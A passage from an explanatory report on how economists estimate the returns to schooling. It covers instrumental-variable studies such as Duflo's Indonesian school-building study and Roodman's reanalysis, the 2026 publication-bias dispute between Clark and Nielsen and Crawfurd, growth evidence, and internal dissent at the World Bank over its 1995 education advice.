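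The 8 percent applies only to the 20 pupils whose schooling the law changed. The other 80 would have had the same schooling without the law, so the comparison doesn't show how much their schooling raised their pay. The division is also valid only if the law affected pay in no other way. If the government hired better teachers in the same year, the method would count any resulting rise in pay as an effect of the extra year at school.

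In 1991 Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used Americans' birthdays as such an instrument. Many states let pupils leave school when they turned sixteen, but children usually started in the autumn of the year in which they turned six. A boy born in January therefore started school almost a year older than a boy born the following December, and he reached the leaving age after less schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, those born from January to March had on average 0.11 years less schooling than the rest and earned 1.1 percent less a week. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in schooling gives a return of about 10 percent per year of schooling, compared with 7 percent from an ordinary regression.

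The difference in schooling is only 0.11 years, so anything else that distinguishes winter babies could change the estimate a lot. If they came from slightly poorer families and earned 0.5 percent less for that reason, the return would fall from 10 percent to about 5.5 percent.

John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker raised a further problem in 1995. To make their estimates more precise, Angrist and Krueger had also let the effect of birthdays differ by year and state of birth. This produced as many as 178 instruments, most of them weak, meaning that they had hardly any effect on schooling. A regression with many weak instruments partly fits accidental patterns in the sample, and those patterns carry the same ability bias as an ordinary estimate. Bound and his co-authors replaced each man's real quarter of birth with a random one. Random birthdays cannot have kept anyone at school, yet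 the method still produced returns close to the ordinary estimate, with margins of error that looked reasonable. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the simple ratio, because it uses one instrument and a very large sample.

The birthday method has given less stable results in Tanzania. *What Factors Drive Individual Misperceptions of the Returns to Schooling in Tanzania?* (2020) compares ordinary returns of 10 to 12 percent with four instrumental estimates ranging from −1 to 9 percent.

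### Why instrumental estimates are often higher

David Card reviewed the studies in 1999 and 2001 and found that instrumental estimates were usually as high as ordinary ones or higher. If ability bias were the main problem, they should be lower. Card's explanation is that pupils leave school for different reasons. One pupil leaves at fourteen because another year would raise her pay by only 4 percent. Another would gain 12 percent but leaves because her family needs her wages or can't borrow. A new school nearby or a change in the law mainly affects pupils like the second one, so the instrumental estimate is close to 12 percent, although the average pupil might gain 8.

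Survey errors can also explain part of the gap, because wrong answers bias estimates downward and a valid instrument removes that bias. Publication bias can contribute too, if journals are more likely to publish large, statistically significant estimates.

Card's pattern does not appear everywhere. In *Education and Earnings in Europe*, Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera (2026) studied European laws that lengthened compulsory schooling. They put the causal return at 5 to 9 percent a year, while their ordinary estimates averaged 9.6 percent. Of the 12 reforms they used, eight produced a statistically clear return. The other four raised average schooling by no more than 0.7 years, which made any effect on earnings hard to detect. They kept only reforms that clearly raised schooling, and selecting reforms this way can bias the results.

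At the other extreme, Duque and Cavalcante (2019), in *Labor Market Outcomes and Early Schooling*, estimated a return of 25.8 percent a year in Brazil, almost twice the Mincer figure. They compared children whose birthdays fell on either side of a cut-off for starting public primary school early. Card's explanation may account for some of the difference. But starting early also changes how old a child is in each grade, which could itself affect later pay.

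### Duflo's study of Indonesia

Most of the early instrumental studies came from rich countries, but the Bank advised poor ones. The French economist Esther Duflo helped fill the gap with a study of Indonesia that the Bank partly funded. The World Bank blog post *Building a school pays for itself* credits the study with helping to launch a "causality revolution" in development economics.

In 1973 the Indonesian government began using money from the oil boom to build primary schools under a programme called INPRES. It built more than 61,000 in six years, about two for every 1,000 children, and doubled the number of primary schools (Duflo 2001, *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia*). Each school had places for 120 pupils and three teachers. The government planned more schools where more children were out of school, and published the number for each district.

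A man's chance of using the new schools depended on where and when he was born. Anyone aged 12 or over in 1974 was too old for primary school when the first new ones opened, while a child of six or younger could attend one throughout. Duflo used a 1995 survey to compare younger and older men in districts that got more schools, then did the same in districts that got fewer. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for some districts being poorer to begin with, as long as schooling and pay would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of districts. The table shows the simplest version of her comparison, for men who worked for a wage.

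| | Districts with more new schools | Districts with fewer new schools |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling of men aged 12–17 in 1974 | 8.02 years | 9.40 years |
| Schooling of men aged 2–6 in 1974 | 8.49 years | 9.76 years |
| Rise in schooling | 0.47 years | 0.36 years |
| Younger men's log pay minus older men's | −0.26 | −0.29 |

The younger men earned less than the older men everywhere because they were at the start of their careers, but the gap was smaller where the government had built more schools. Relative to the older men, the younger men in those areas gained 0.12 more years of schooling and 0.026 more in log pay than the younger men elsewhere. Dividing the pay gain by the schooling gain gives a return of about 22 percent per year of schooling. Neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero, so this calculation is only an illustration.

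Duflo's main estimates used the exact number of schools planned in each district. For each new school per 1,000 children, boys young enough to attend got 0.12 to 0.19 more years of schooling overall. Those who later worked for a wage got 0.20 to 0.26 more years and earned 1.5 to 2.7 percent more. These gains imply a return of 6.8 to 10.6 percent per year of schooling.

She checked the design by comparing two groups of men who were too old to have used the new schools, those aged 12 to 17 in 1974 and those aged 18 to 24. She found almost no difference linked to the programme. The extra schooling was also mostly at primary level, which fits a programme that built primary schools.

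An ordinary regression on the same data gave a return of 7.8 percent, well within the range of the instrumental estimates. Duflo therefore found no evidence that family and community background greatly inflates ordinary estimates in developing countries. Both the ordinary and instrumental estimates were lower than the returns Psacharopoulos had reported for such countries.

The pay data covered only about 40 percent of the men, because the survey did not record what farmers and other self-employed people earned. When Duflo filled in their incomes from another survey, the estimated return fell to between 3.5 and 7.5 percent. Bennell had made a similar complaint about the African studies.

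### Roodman's reanalysis

David Roodman re-examined the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was considering whether to fund education. He published a plain-language account, *Does Putting Kids in School Now Put Money in Their Pockets Later?* (Roodman 2022), and a technical comment, *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia: Comment* (Roodman 2022), which he kept revising until October 2025.

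Duflo promptly sent him her data and code, and he reproduced her main results exactly. He then checked the number of planned schools against the original government documents and found different figures for about a tenth of the districts. Correcting them had little effect on the main estimates.

His other changes had more effect. The government had assigned schools to districts rather than to individuals, so thousands of men from one district don't count as thousands of independent observations. Roodman widened the margins of error to allow for this, as economists now do, partly because of a later paper Duflo co-wrote. He also adjusted for the survey's oversampling of some groups, including better-off households. The table shows his estimates of the extra schooling from each new school per 1,000 children. The last column repeats the calculation for men who were too old to benefit, scaled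 to cover the same number of years.

| Version | Men aged 2–6 in 1974 | Men too old to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo's original | 0.12 years | 0.015 years |
| Data corrected | 0.12 years | 0.013 years |
| Sampling adjusted as well | 0.077 years | 0.083 years |

With the last adjustment, schooling rose as fast among men who could not have used the new schools as among those who could. Districts with many new schools may already have been catching up.

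Dividing by such an uncertain change in schooling makes the return unstable. If the programme added 0.2 years of schooling and raised pay by 1.5 percent, the return is 7.5 percent. If it added only 0.02 years with the same rise in pay, the return is 75 percent, and if it added nothing, the ratio has no meaning. The F statistic measures how strongly an instrument predicts schooling, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. Roodman got less than 8 for Duflo's simpler instrument and less than 2 for the set of instruments she used most. In his 2022 account, he widened her 95 percent range for the return from 1–15 percent to between −44 and 164 percent. His 70 percent range was 0 to 23 percent, so the data were still more consistent with a positive return than a negative one.

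He found another explanation for the pay results. In 1995 an Indonesian graduate aged 21 earned 18 percent more an hour than a man of the same age who had left school before the fourth grade. Among men aged 61, graduates earned more than seven times as much. Pay therefore rises steeply with age in districts that produce many graduates and hardly at all in districts that produce many labourers. The poorer districts got more schools, so the pay gap between old and young would have been smaller there even if the new schools had had no effect. Duflo's method would count this smaller gap as a gain in pay from the schools.

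*Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2015) had raised a related problem. Schooling rose by 0.47 years in districts with more new schools, but also by 0.36 years in the others. If a year of schooling raised pay by 8 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, pay would rise by 3.76 and 3.60 percent. Dividing the difference in pay growth by the 0.11-year difference in schooling gives a return of about 1.5 percent, far below the return in either group. If the two returns were swapped, the method would give over 16 percent.

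### The timing of the change

A slow process such as catching up should not suddenly bend the trends in schooling and pay. Roodman therefore tested whether both trends bent upwards at the group of children who were 12 in 1974, when the new schools first became available.

In the 1995 data, pay did bend upwards. Depending on the version, the bend implied a pay gain of 3 to 6.5 percent for each school per 1,000 children, larger than Duflo's lowest estimate of 1.5 percent. Total schooling barely bent, which is puzzling if schooling caused the rise in pay. Later surveys of the same generation showed a somewhat clearer bend in schooling and a weaker one in pay.

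The clearest change was in the share of boys who reached the final year of primary school. Indonesia was also expanding secondary schools in those years, and demand for them grew fastest in cities and in East Java, where districts tended to get fewer primary schools per child. This pattern may have hidden part of the primary programme's effect on total schooling.

Much still depends on Duflo's decision to adjust for the number of children in each district. She had noted in a working paper that this adjustment mattered for the pay results. When Roodman removed it from her original calculation, a 1.5 percent gain in pay became a 1.4 percent loss. He thought estimates that included the adjustment deserved "some discount, but not a complete discount", because she might have chosen it after seeing its effect.

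Roodman's conclusion became more favourable to Duflo over time. In November 2022 he was "skeptical that the paper made its case", and a method designed to remove the effect of widening pay gaps showed no gain in pay. In later versions he dropped a set of wages he had estimated for 2005 and used more of the later surveys. The same method then showed gains among the lowest-paid men, who were the most likely to have needed a new primary school. By October 2025 he had concluded that the simplest story, in which the new schools increased schooling and schooling raised pay, explained the results best. He added that "my certainty is low" and that the evidence would hardly persuade a strong sceptic. He still thought the size of the return was almost impossible to measure precisely.

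Duflo does not seem to have published a reply, and her CV of July 2026 lists none among her recent journal articles. She had already warned in her original paper that its central assumption, that schooling would otherwise have risen equally in both groups of districts, "should not be taken for granted". Most of the methods Roodman used to widen the margins of error became standard after 2001.

The Indonesian study is now weak evidence for a return of 7 or 10 percent, but it is still some evidence that building schools can raise pay. *Building Opportunity* (Lucas and McEwan 2026), a newer study of Chile, supports the general claim. It found that people who grew up while the government was building schools there got more schooling and did better in the labour market as adults.

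### What this means for primary schools and universities

A study of a school-building programme measures what additional schools did for the children they brought in, which an average rate of return does not. Duflo also compared the programme's costs with its benefits and estimated that it would return between 7.5 and 11.8 percent a year, depending on future growth and the cost of raising taxes. In Psacharopoulos's 1994 compilation, the average social return to primary schooling in Asia was 19.9 percent.

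Unlike his, her calculation left out the work that pupils would otherwise have done, which raised the estimated return. It also relied on Indonesia's rapid growth. If the economy had grown by only 2 percent a year from 1973, the return would have been between 3.3 and 5.9 percent, below the 8 to 10 percent that the Bank expected from other investments. She assumed that higher pay reflected higher output, so any signalling would reduce the return further.

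INPRES changed schooling only at primary level, so this evidence doesn't show that Indonesia should have built universities instead. Duflo wrote that returns to secondary education might differ. She noted that ordinary estimates from developing countries suggested that later years of schooling might pay more than earlier ones, but those estimates have the same ability bias that her study was meant to remove.

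To rank the levels of schooling by their causal returns, researchers would need a convincing instrument for each level in the same country. *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (2021) uses the distance from the community head's office to the nearest secondary school as an instrument for upper secondary schooling in Indonesia, but describes this instrument's validity as contestable. Families who live near a secondary school may also live near better jobs.

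Even two perfect instruments would estimate returns for different groups of people. INPRES mostly helped children in thinly populated areas who had no school nearby, while distance to a secondary school matters for teenagers who have already finished primary. If pay rose 8 percent per year of schooling for the first group and 12 percent for the second, the difference might come from the pupils rather than the level of schooling.

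The levels are also hard to separate because one leads to the next. In Europe, Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera found that people affected by laws lengthening compulsory schooling were 14.7 percentage points more likely to get a degree, although the laws did not require one. They used the same laws to estimate a return of 10.3 percent to tertiary education. But the laws also gave more schooling to people who never went to university, and their higher pay can be wrongly counted as part of the return to degrees. The results don't measure the return to primary schooling, which almost all Europeans complete.

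Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems. Psacharopoulos had thought it unethical to assign schooling by lottery, but Duflo and her colleagues later used a lottery to award secondary school scholarships in Ghana. The lottery gives a cleaner estimate for secondary schooling than any school-leaving law could. A government choosing between primary schools and universities would still need comparable evidence for both, and the public cost of a place in each.

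## What pooled studies and growth data show

A single natural experiment rarely gives a precise return to schooling, so economists also pool the results of many. Pooling helps if the errors in separate studies cancel out, but not if researchers or journals hold back disappointing results, because the published estimates are then too high on average. In 2026 this problem led to a dispute over whether a year of schooling raises pay by about 6 percent or hardly at all.

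### Clark and Nielsen's 79 estimates

Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, collected 79 estimates from 53 papers, most of which used laws that raised the school-leaving age. The average estimate was a return of 8.2 percent per year of schooling. After allowing for missing results, Clark and Nielsen argued that the true return was between 0 and 3 percent.

Their first argument uses the standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth by chance. Economists usually call a result statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. A study with a standard error of 1 point therefore needs an estimate of about 2 percent to be significant, while a study with a standard error of 5 points needs almost 10 percent. If the true return is 3 percent and journals publish only significant results, the less precise study will appear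 only when chance has made its estimate much too high.

Publication bias should therefore make the less precise studies report higher returns. Clark and Nielsen found that each extra point of standard error went with a return 1.42 points higher. They fitted a straight line to the estimates and extended it to a standard error of zero, where a perfectly precise study would be, which gave a return of about 3 percent. They found no clear slope like this among 819 ordinary Mincer coefficients.

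Their other argument is about the shape of the distribution. If returns were normally distributed (in a bell curve) around 8.2 percent, about 10 of the 79 estimates should have fallen between 0 and 4 percent, but 19 did. Only eight were negative. The positive estimates looked like the upper half of a bell curve centred near zero, so Clark and Nielsen inferred that most of the lower half had never been published. If the centre were exactly zero, about 60 negative estimates would be missing.

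Studies can produce negative estimates even if schooling lowers no one's pay. If the true return is 3 percent and the standard error is 5 percentage points, more than a quarter of studies will give a negative estimate by chance. A researcher who gets one may suspect a mistake and abandon the study.

Clark and Nielsen could not show whether researchers or journals were responsible. One of their figures suggests that journals were not the main cause. When they left out working papers, the average return fell from 8.2 to 7.2 percent, so the 11 estimates from working papers must have averaged about 14 percent. If journals were rejecting low estimates, published estimates should have been higher than those in working papers.

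Weak instruments could also explain part of the slope, because they tend to produce large, imprecise estimates. When Clark and Nielsen kept only the 39 estimates with very strong instruments, the slope fell by half, to 0.70, and was barely significant. If weak instruments are part of the explanation, the average return would still be too high, but that part of the bias would come from the method rather than from hidden results.

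### Crawfurd's reanalysis

Lee Crawfurd, an economist at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, applied the standard corrections for publication bias to the same data. In a comment with the same title as the original, *The Returns to Education*, Crawfurd (2026) reported a return of around 5 to 6 percent. The table shows the main results, most of which are for the 71 estimates that came with a standard error.

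| Correction | How it works | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Nielsen's line | Extends a straight line to perfect precision, counting all estimates equally | about 3% |
| PET | Draws the same kind of line, but gives precise estimates more weight | 6.4% |
| PEESE | Uses a curve that is nearly flat among the most precise estimates | 6.1% |
| PEESE with more even weights | Allows for real differences between studies | 5.0–5.4% |
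| WAAP | Averages only the 33 most precise estimates | 6.1% |
| Trim-and-fill | Adds estimates where the distribution looks lopsided (it added none) | 6.2% |
| Andrews–Kasy | Estimates how much likelier significant results are to be published | 5.3% |
| MAIVE, unweighted | Judges precision by sample size instead of the reported standard error | 2.6% |
| MAIVE, weighted | Does the same, but gives precise estimates more weight | 6.9% |

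The Andrews–Kasy method compares how many significant and insignificant results appear. Crawfurd found that insignificant results were about half as likely to be published as significant ones, so for each one in print, another was probably missing. Crawfurd agrees with Clark and Nielsen that there is some publication bias, but no sign of researchers adjusting their calculations to get just past the threshold for significance.

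Most of the gap between 3 and 6 percent comes from how the estimates are weighted. In a standard weighted calculation, an estimate with a standard error of 1 point counts 25 times as much as one with a standard error of 5. This weighting makes sense if every study measures the same return, because the most precise studies then come closest to it. But Crawfurd attributed 95.6 percent of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. The true returns had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If they follow a bell curve around 6 percent, about two thirds lie between 1.5 and 10.5 percent, and roughly one in eleven is negative.

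With differences this large, a very precise study of one country's law may be a poor guide to other countries. In the simplest weighted average that Clark and Nielsen calculated, two of the estimates had 55 percent of the weight.

Crawfurd allowed for this by also using more even weights. The curve then gave 5.0 to 5.4 percent, but the straight line gave only 3.3 to 3.9 percent, close to Clark and Nielsen's figure. Crawfurd followed a common rule of using the line only to test whether the return is above zero, then taking its size from the curve. The curve is preferable for a good reason, which is that a precise study of a real effect will usually be statistically significant without any luck. Even so, the choice between a line and a curve accounts for much of the remaining disagreement.

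The unweighted 2.6 percent is also a problem for Crawfurd's argument, because it comes from the recommended default version of MAIVE. Crawfurd showed that the figure is low because it leaves out the weights, but did not show that the weights are right. The comment's summary, that "every method" points to around 5 to 6 percent, is too strong.

Crawfurd also argued that PET and PEESE tend to miss real effects, and that their 6 percent should therefore be a minimum. But Clark and Nielsen had cited a comparison with large replication projects in which the corrected estimates were still 31 percent too high. If the 6.1 percent estimate were too high by the same proportion, the true figure would be about 4.7 percent.

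Crawfurd's case against the bell curve is stronger. An ordinary bell curve fitted to all the estimates is centred on 8 percent. The centre moves to zero only if one assumes in advance that negative results are missing. Crawfurd tested that procedure on 200 simulated datasets with a true average of 6 percent and no missing studies. The median estimate was 2.75 percent, and none reached 6.

The invented returns followed a log-normal distribution, which has no negative values and a long tail of high ones. With the mean of 6 percent and the spread that Crawfurd chose, half the values lie below 4.2 percent. Clark and Nielsen's procedure treats that cluster of low values as the middle of a bell curve.

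Clark and Nielsen have written a reply, which Crawfurd links to in a blog post, *School Pays, Even If There Is Publication Bias*. Their original article had already considered a log-normal distribution, which the economist Rachael Meager had suggested. They calculated that, with that distribution and chance errors included, estimates would be most common between 4 and 8 percent rather than between 0 and 4, and more of them would be negative than in the published studies.

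A log-normal distribution therefore doesn't fully explain the cluster near zero. Missing studies are one other possible explanation. Another is that some laws kept pupils at school without raising their pay, while others raised it a good deal. Jörn-Steffen Pischke and Till von Wachter, for example, found no return to an extra year of compulsory schooling in Germany.

The evidence fits an average return of between 3 and 6 percent for these laws better than a return near zero. Clark and Nielsen have moved in this direction since a 2024 draft in which they concluded, from 66 estimates, that the return was "close to 0".

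Crawfurd wrote that even a 5 percent return would pass any plausible cost-benefit test, but that depends on what the schooling costs. In the imaginary country, adults who never went to school earn 700 a year. If each of six years of primary school raises pay by 5 percent, someone who completes all six earns 238 a year more. If a child's work is worth 200 a year and the government spends 50 a year on each pupil, the short-cut social return is 16 percent. It falls to 9 percent, about what the Bank expected from other investments, if each year of school raises pay by 3 percent, and to 3 percent if each year raises pay by 1 percent. A finance minister would therefore have good reason to care whether Crawfurd or Clark and Nielsen are right.

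### Why another review finds 10 percent

Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, who compiled ordinary estimates of returns to education worldwide, have also compiled causal estimates. Their *Causal Returns to Education* (2025) reports an average return of 9.7 percent across 182 instrumental variable estimates, compared with 7.0 percent for ordinary estimates from the same studies. A revised version (2026) includes 191 estimates from 54 countries, with an average of about 10 percent.

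Their sample is broader than Clark and Nielsen's. It includes studies that compare twins or use the distance to a college as an instrument, and some of these measure the return to university. Clark and Nielsen included only studies based on school-leaving laws and similar rules because they thought these controlled best for ability. They pointed out that twins can differ in ability even though they share their genes, and that this may be why one stays at school longer.

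Patrinos and Psacharopoulos also accepted only studies that reported both an ordinary and an instrumental estimate. Clark and Nielsen included 22 estimates from other methods, such as comparing people born just before and just after a cut-off date. These averaged 3.4 percent, while their 57 instrumental estimates averaged 10.1 percent, almost the same as in the larger review.

Crawfurd suggested that the gap between 5 and 10 percent arises because pupils who would otherwise drop out gain less than average from another year of school. Card, followed by Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, had suggested that the same pupils gain more than average, which would explain why instrumental estimates are so high. The two explanations can't both be right for the same laws. A simpler reason for much of the gap is that Crawfurd's 5 percent is corrected for publication bias and the 10 percent is not.

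Patrinos and Psacharopoulos considered large negative returns implausible, and wrote that reviews of more than 700 recent studies had found no zero or negative estimates. But their table of well-known causal studies lists the German return as 0.0 percent. The 700 studies were probably mostly ordinary Mincer regressions, which cannot establish causal returns.

Economists have known about the problem since at least 1999, when Ashenfelter, Harmon and Oosterbeek found evidence of "file drawer" bias, the tendency of researchers not to publish unwelcome results, in *A review of estimates of the schooling/earnings relationship*. After they corrected for it, the differences between methods became much smaller. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos report that the correction removed about two thirds of the gap between instrumental and ordinary estimates. Clark and Nielsen report that it lowered the average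 instrumental return only from 8.6 to 8.1 percent. Their own correction, which used a different method, produced a far larger reduction.

These reviews are less useful for the Bank's advice on school levels. Only 14 of Clark and Nielsen's 53 papers covered countries outside the West. Estimates from poor and middle-income countries averaged 11.3 percent, compared with 6.6 percent from rich ones, but they were half as precise. Once Clark and Nielsen adjusted for precision, the difference disappeared.

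Clark and Nielsen checked whether the return depended on the age at which pupils could leave school before the law changed, which ranged from 10 to 16. If early schooling raised pay most, the return should have been higher where the laws affected younger children. The return fell by 0.93 points for each extra year of age, but this could easily have been due to chance. Even a clear fall would not account for what each level of education costs the government, and the laws did not apply to universities.

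### The missing growth

Schooling may raise people's pay without raising a country's output, for example if diplomas only signal ability. Economists can look for this by checking whether countries that expanded schooling grew faster.

Suppose the average worker's schooling rises from three years to six over 25 years, and each extra year of schooling makes a worker 10 percent more productive. Workers then become about a third more productive. If wages make up two thirds of national income, the extra schooling should add almost 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

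Pritchett (2001) looked for this extra growth in *Where Has All the Education Gone?*, published in the Bank's own economics journal. He converted each country's average years of schooling into "educational capital", the value of the extra pay that schooling would bring if each year of it raised wages by 10 percent. He then compared the growth of educational capital with the growth of output per worker between 1960 and the mid-1980s, allowing for investment in machines and buildings.

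Output grew faster in countries whose physical capital grew faster, but the estimated effect of growth in educational capital was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Pritchett gave three possible explanations, and thought their importance varied from country to country:

- **Rewards for unproductive work.** Educated people may have used their skills in ways that paid well but added nothing to output, such as obtaining bribes or unneeded government jobs. From the 1960s, for example, Egypt promised every university graduate a public job.
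- **Little demand for skills.** The number of educated workers may have grown much faster than the number of jobs that needed them, as Bennell described in Ghana.
- **Poor teaching.** Pupils may have spent years in school without learning much.

Pay data can help distinguish between these explanations. If demand for skills had not kept up with the supply of educated workers, their pay advantage should have shrunk. The Bank's compilations mostly show a stable return, although they contain little data on farmers and the self-employed. A stable return is easier to reconcile with educated workers doing unproductive work that pays well. The return could also stay stable despite poor teaching if employers reward certificates regardless of what the holder knows.

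Pritchett's measure may also have hidden a real effect. On his definition, educational capital more than triples when average schooling rises from half a year to a year and a half, but grows by only 19 percent when schooling rises from eight years to nine. According to the Mincer equation, pay rises by the same proportion in both cases. Assuming that a given percentage rise in educational capital always has the same effect can therefore hide the benefit of schooling.

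Other economists blamed the schooling data. In 2001 Alan Krueger and Mikael Lindahl argued that errors in the data distorted results most when researchers studied changes over short periods. Suppose the recorded figure for each country's average schooling is typically wrong by half a year. If countries' actual schooling typically differs from the average by three years, errors make up less than 3 percent of the variation between them. But the actual change in schooling over five years might typically differ from the average change by only 0.4 years, and errors would then make up about three quarters of the variation. As in the pay studies, such errors push the estimated effect of schooling towards zero.

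Krueger and Lindahl found that, over longer periods, increases in schooling went with at least as much growth as the pay studies would predict, though the result depended on how they allowed for physical capital. Daniel Cohen and Marcelo Soto later built a new set of schooling data and also found a positive effect, which they reported in their 2007 article *Growth and human capital: good data, good results*.

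Pritchett had tried to correct the errors in one set of schooling data by using another, and still found no benefit from schooling. This method works only if the errors in the two sets are unrelated, but both sets relied partly on the same enrolment statistics.

A positive link would not show that schooling caused the growth, either. Mark Bils and Peter Klenow pointed out in 2000 that people have more reason to stay in school when they expect the economy to grow. The replies weaken Pritchett's claim that the benefit was missing, but they do not establish how large the benefit was. Pritchett (2024) returned to the puzzle, although he also described the spread of schooling since 1950 as "one of the most striking successes" of its time.

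### From years of schooling to learning

A year in a good school and a year in a bad one count equally towards average years of schooling. In a 2012 article, Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann tried instead to measure what pupils had learned, by combining international maths and science tests taken between 1964 and 2003 into one average score for each of 50 countries. They compared these scores with economic growth between 1960 and 2000.

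Countries' incomes in 1960 and their years of schooling explained about a quarter of the differences in growth between them. When Hanushek and Woessmann added test scores, the share explained rose to about three quarters, and years of schooling no longer made a clear difference. A country whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. Over forty years, that would more than double its income relative to an otherwise identical country. But one standard deviation is a very large improvement, equal to several years of learning in many school systems.

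These results supported Pritchett's suggestion that some countries had expanded schooling without much learning. They also supported a change in international targets. The Millennium Development Goal for education had emphasized enrolment, while the goal that replaced it also called for good-quality education (Pritchett 2020).

Many of the pupils in Hanushek and Woessmann's data took the tests late in the period studied or after it, so their skills could not have caused growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Hanushek and Woessmann replied that countries' scores changed slowly, and they found a similar link between early test scores and later growth. In 2017, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared the scores with growth in the years when the tested pupils would have been working, and found a much weaker link.

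High scores may also reflect something else that helps growth, such as honest government or parents who push their children. East Asian countries had both high scores and fast growth, and the link was weaker when they were left out. To separate the effect of schools from other national traits, Hanushek and Woessmann looked at immigrants in the United States. Those who had gone to school in high-scoring countries earned more, but those from the same countries who had gone to American schools did not. This is good evidence that American employers value what schools teach, but it does not confirm that the effect on national growth is as large as 2 points a year.

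Another of Hanushek and Woessmann's findings matters more to a minister dividing money between levels of education. Growth was faster where more pupils reached a basic standard and where more scored very highly. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share reaching the basic standard was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more growth a year, and the same increase in the share of high scorers with about 1.3 points. The second increase would be harder to achieve, because on average only about one pupil in twenty scored that highly. The tests were also taken by schoolchildren, so the results cannot show whether the next dollar should go to a primary school or a university.

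## How the World Bank resisted criticism and then changed its advice

Most of the World Bank's education managers objected to the primary-first advice in early 1995, when few of the causal and growth studies had appeared. The Bank published the advice anyway and moved away from it only gradually over the next two decades.

### The 1995 paper and the protest

The managers were objecting to *Priorities and strategies for education*, a review by Burnett and his team (1995). According to the British education newspaper Tes, it was the Bank's first overall review of education since 1980. It mentioned rates of return far more often than the 1980 paper had, and Bennell found that three of its six main reforms relied heavily on them. Under those three, governments would give education a higher priority, spend public money on basic schooling while families paid more for university, and look more closely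 at what pupils learned and later earned.

The dispute had begun with the Bank's 1994 paper on higher education. Heyneman was by then one of the Bank's division chiefs, responsible for Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He recalled that the chiefs had approved the text, but the published version contained a passage they had never cleared. It stated that primary and secondary schooling would remain the Bank's top priority in countries that still lacked adequate schooling at those levels.

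Some of the chiefs worked with countries that the advice did not fit. Borrowers such as Russia, Chile and Malaysia often already had all their children in primary school and wanted help with universities, school vouchers or performance standards. Heyneman thought it would be political suicide to propose moving money out of higher education in Russia. The regional staff replied "Take it out" when a draft summary of the 1995 paper suggested that higher education could become or remain largely private.

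In a note of 18 November 1994, the chiefs complained that the evidence on returns was weak and came from a few traditional borrowers. They wanted the paper to consider other reasons for public spending, such as fairness and the national interest. They also said it neglected higher education, although by their account more than half of the Bank's education loans went to post-secondary education. That share looks too high, because the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group put tertiary education at about a quarter of education lending since 1963. The chiefs may have been counting other kinds of training or only recent loans.

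The drafts hardly changed. The leaders of four of the six regions met at night in a park, where nobody would overhear them, and agreed to protest to their vice presidents. On 2 February 1995, 20 of the 26 division chiefs signed a memorandum asking the Bank not to send the paper to its Board, which represents the member governments. Two others agreed but would not sign, one disagreed, and three were travelling. The Bank re-edited the paper but kept its main argument.

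Heyneman is the only witness cited here for the meeting and the memorandum, and he was on the losing side. But Bennell, who read the published paper as an outsider, also suspected that Bank economists were uneasy about the estimates. The paper now counted lower secondary school as basic education, and it put basic education first only in countries that had not yet enrolled nearly all their children. Bennell objected that if returns decide the order, the level with the highest return should come first however many children already attend. But the condition made the advice more sensible for countries like Russia, which may be why the paper included it.

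Heyneman then published his own objections in *Prospects*, a UNESCO journal. He thought the Bank would probably fire him and warned his children that the family might have to sell the house. By the dates he gives, he stayed at the Bank for about three more years.

### What kept the advice in place

Japan pressed the World Bank to study East Asia's rapid growth and helped pay for the study. In 1996 the political economist Robert Wade argued that the Bank's editing had pulled the study back towards the Bank's existing views on free markets, and he called this "paradigm maintenance". Robin Broad, of American University, later applied the term to the Bank's whole research department after interviewing a couple of dozen current and former staff.

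In a 2014 summary for the Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of the Bank, Broad mostly described everyday incentives in hiring, promotion, review and publicity. A former employee told her that a respected mainstream economist needed only one signature to publish a paper, while a critical paper went through endless reviews "until the author gives up".

Uneven review can distort a body of research in the same way as publication bias. Suppose researchers write 50 papers that support a policy and 50 that question it, and reviewers pass 45 of the supportive papers but only 15 of the critical ones. Three quarters of the published papers will support the policy, and even someone who reads all of them will get the wrong impression. In the education dispute, control over the final text mattered more than control over research, and 20 signatories could not overrule the office of the Senior Vice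 President for Policy.

Employees also had reasons not to complain. Broad found that researchers faced yearly reviews and could expect a permanent post only after about five years. They spent a third of their time helping lending staff, who preferred researchers likely to get a project approved. The Bank's generous pay made leaving expensive. Heyneman's case shows that fear of dismissal could be strong even when the Bank did not dismiss someone who spoke out.

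Broad drew many of her examples from research on trade, and her interviewees were anonymous. The outside panel that Angus Deaton led in 2006 provides stronger evidence. It asked 25 evaluators to read a large random sample of the Bank's research projects from 1998 to 2005. The panel, which included Banerjee, concluded that the work on globalization, aid and pensions showed "a serious failure of the checks and balances" between research and advocacy. In a passage quoted in the Bretton Woods Project's *Knowledge Bank-rupted* (2007), the panel wrote that technically flawed "(non) evidence" had supported some strong policy positions.

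The panel did not blame this entirely on bad faith. It suspected that managers had fallen behind their own researchers in understanding statistics, and so trusted some results too much, such as comparisons of growth, poverty and aid across countries.

### Citations and exact-looking numbers

The table shows Heyneman's counts of the references in the Bank's 1995 education paper and its 2011 education strategy. The 5 percent for other agencies in 1995 is what remains after the other three shares.

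| Source of the reference | 1995 paper | 2011 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Bank policy papers | 13% | 26% |
| Bank staff | 32% | 16% |
| Other aid agencies | about 5% | 29% |
| Everyone else | about 50% | 28% |

Heyneman concluded that the Bank had become more insular. His figures support this only if other aid agencies count as insiders, because the share of references to the Bank's own work fell slightly, from 45 to 42 percent. The larger change was from citing outside researchers to citing other agencies. Many of those agencies had followed the Bank's lead on primary schooling, so citing them would not necessarily have brought in an independent view. For comparison, Heyneman found that 89 percent of the references in a 2006 US National Academy of Sciences report on basic education were to other academic sources.

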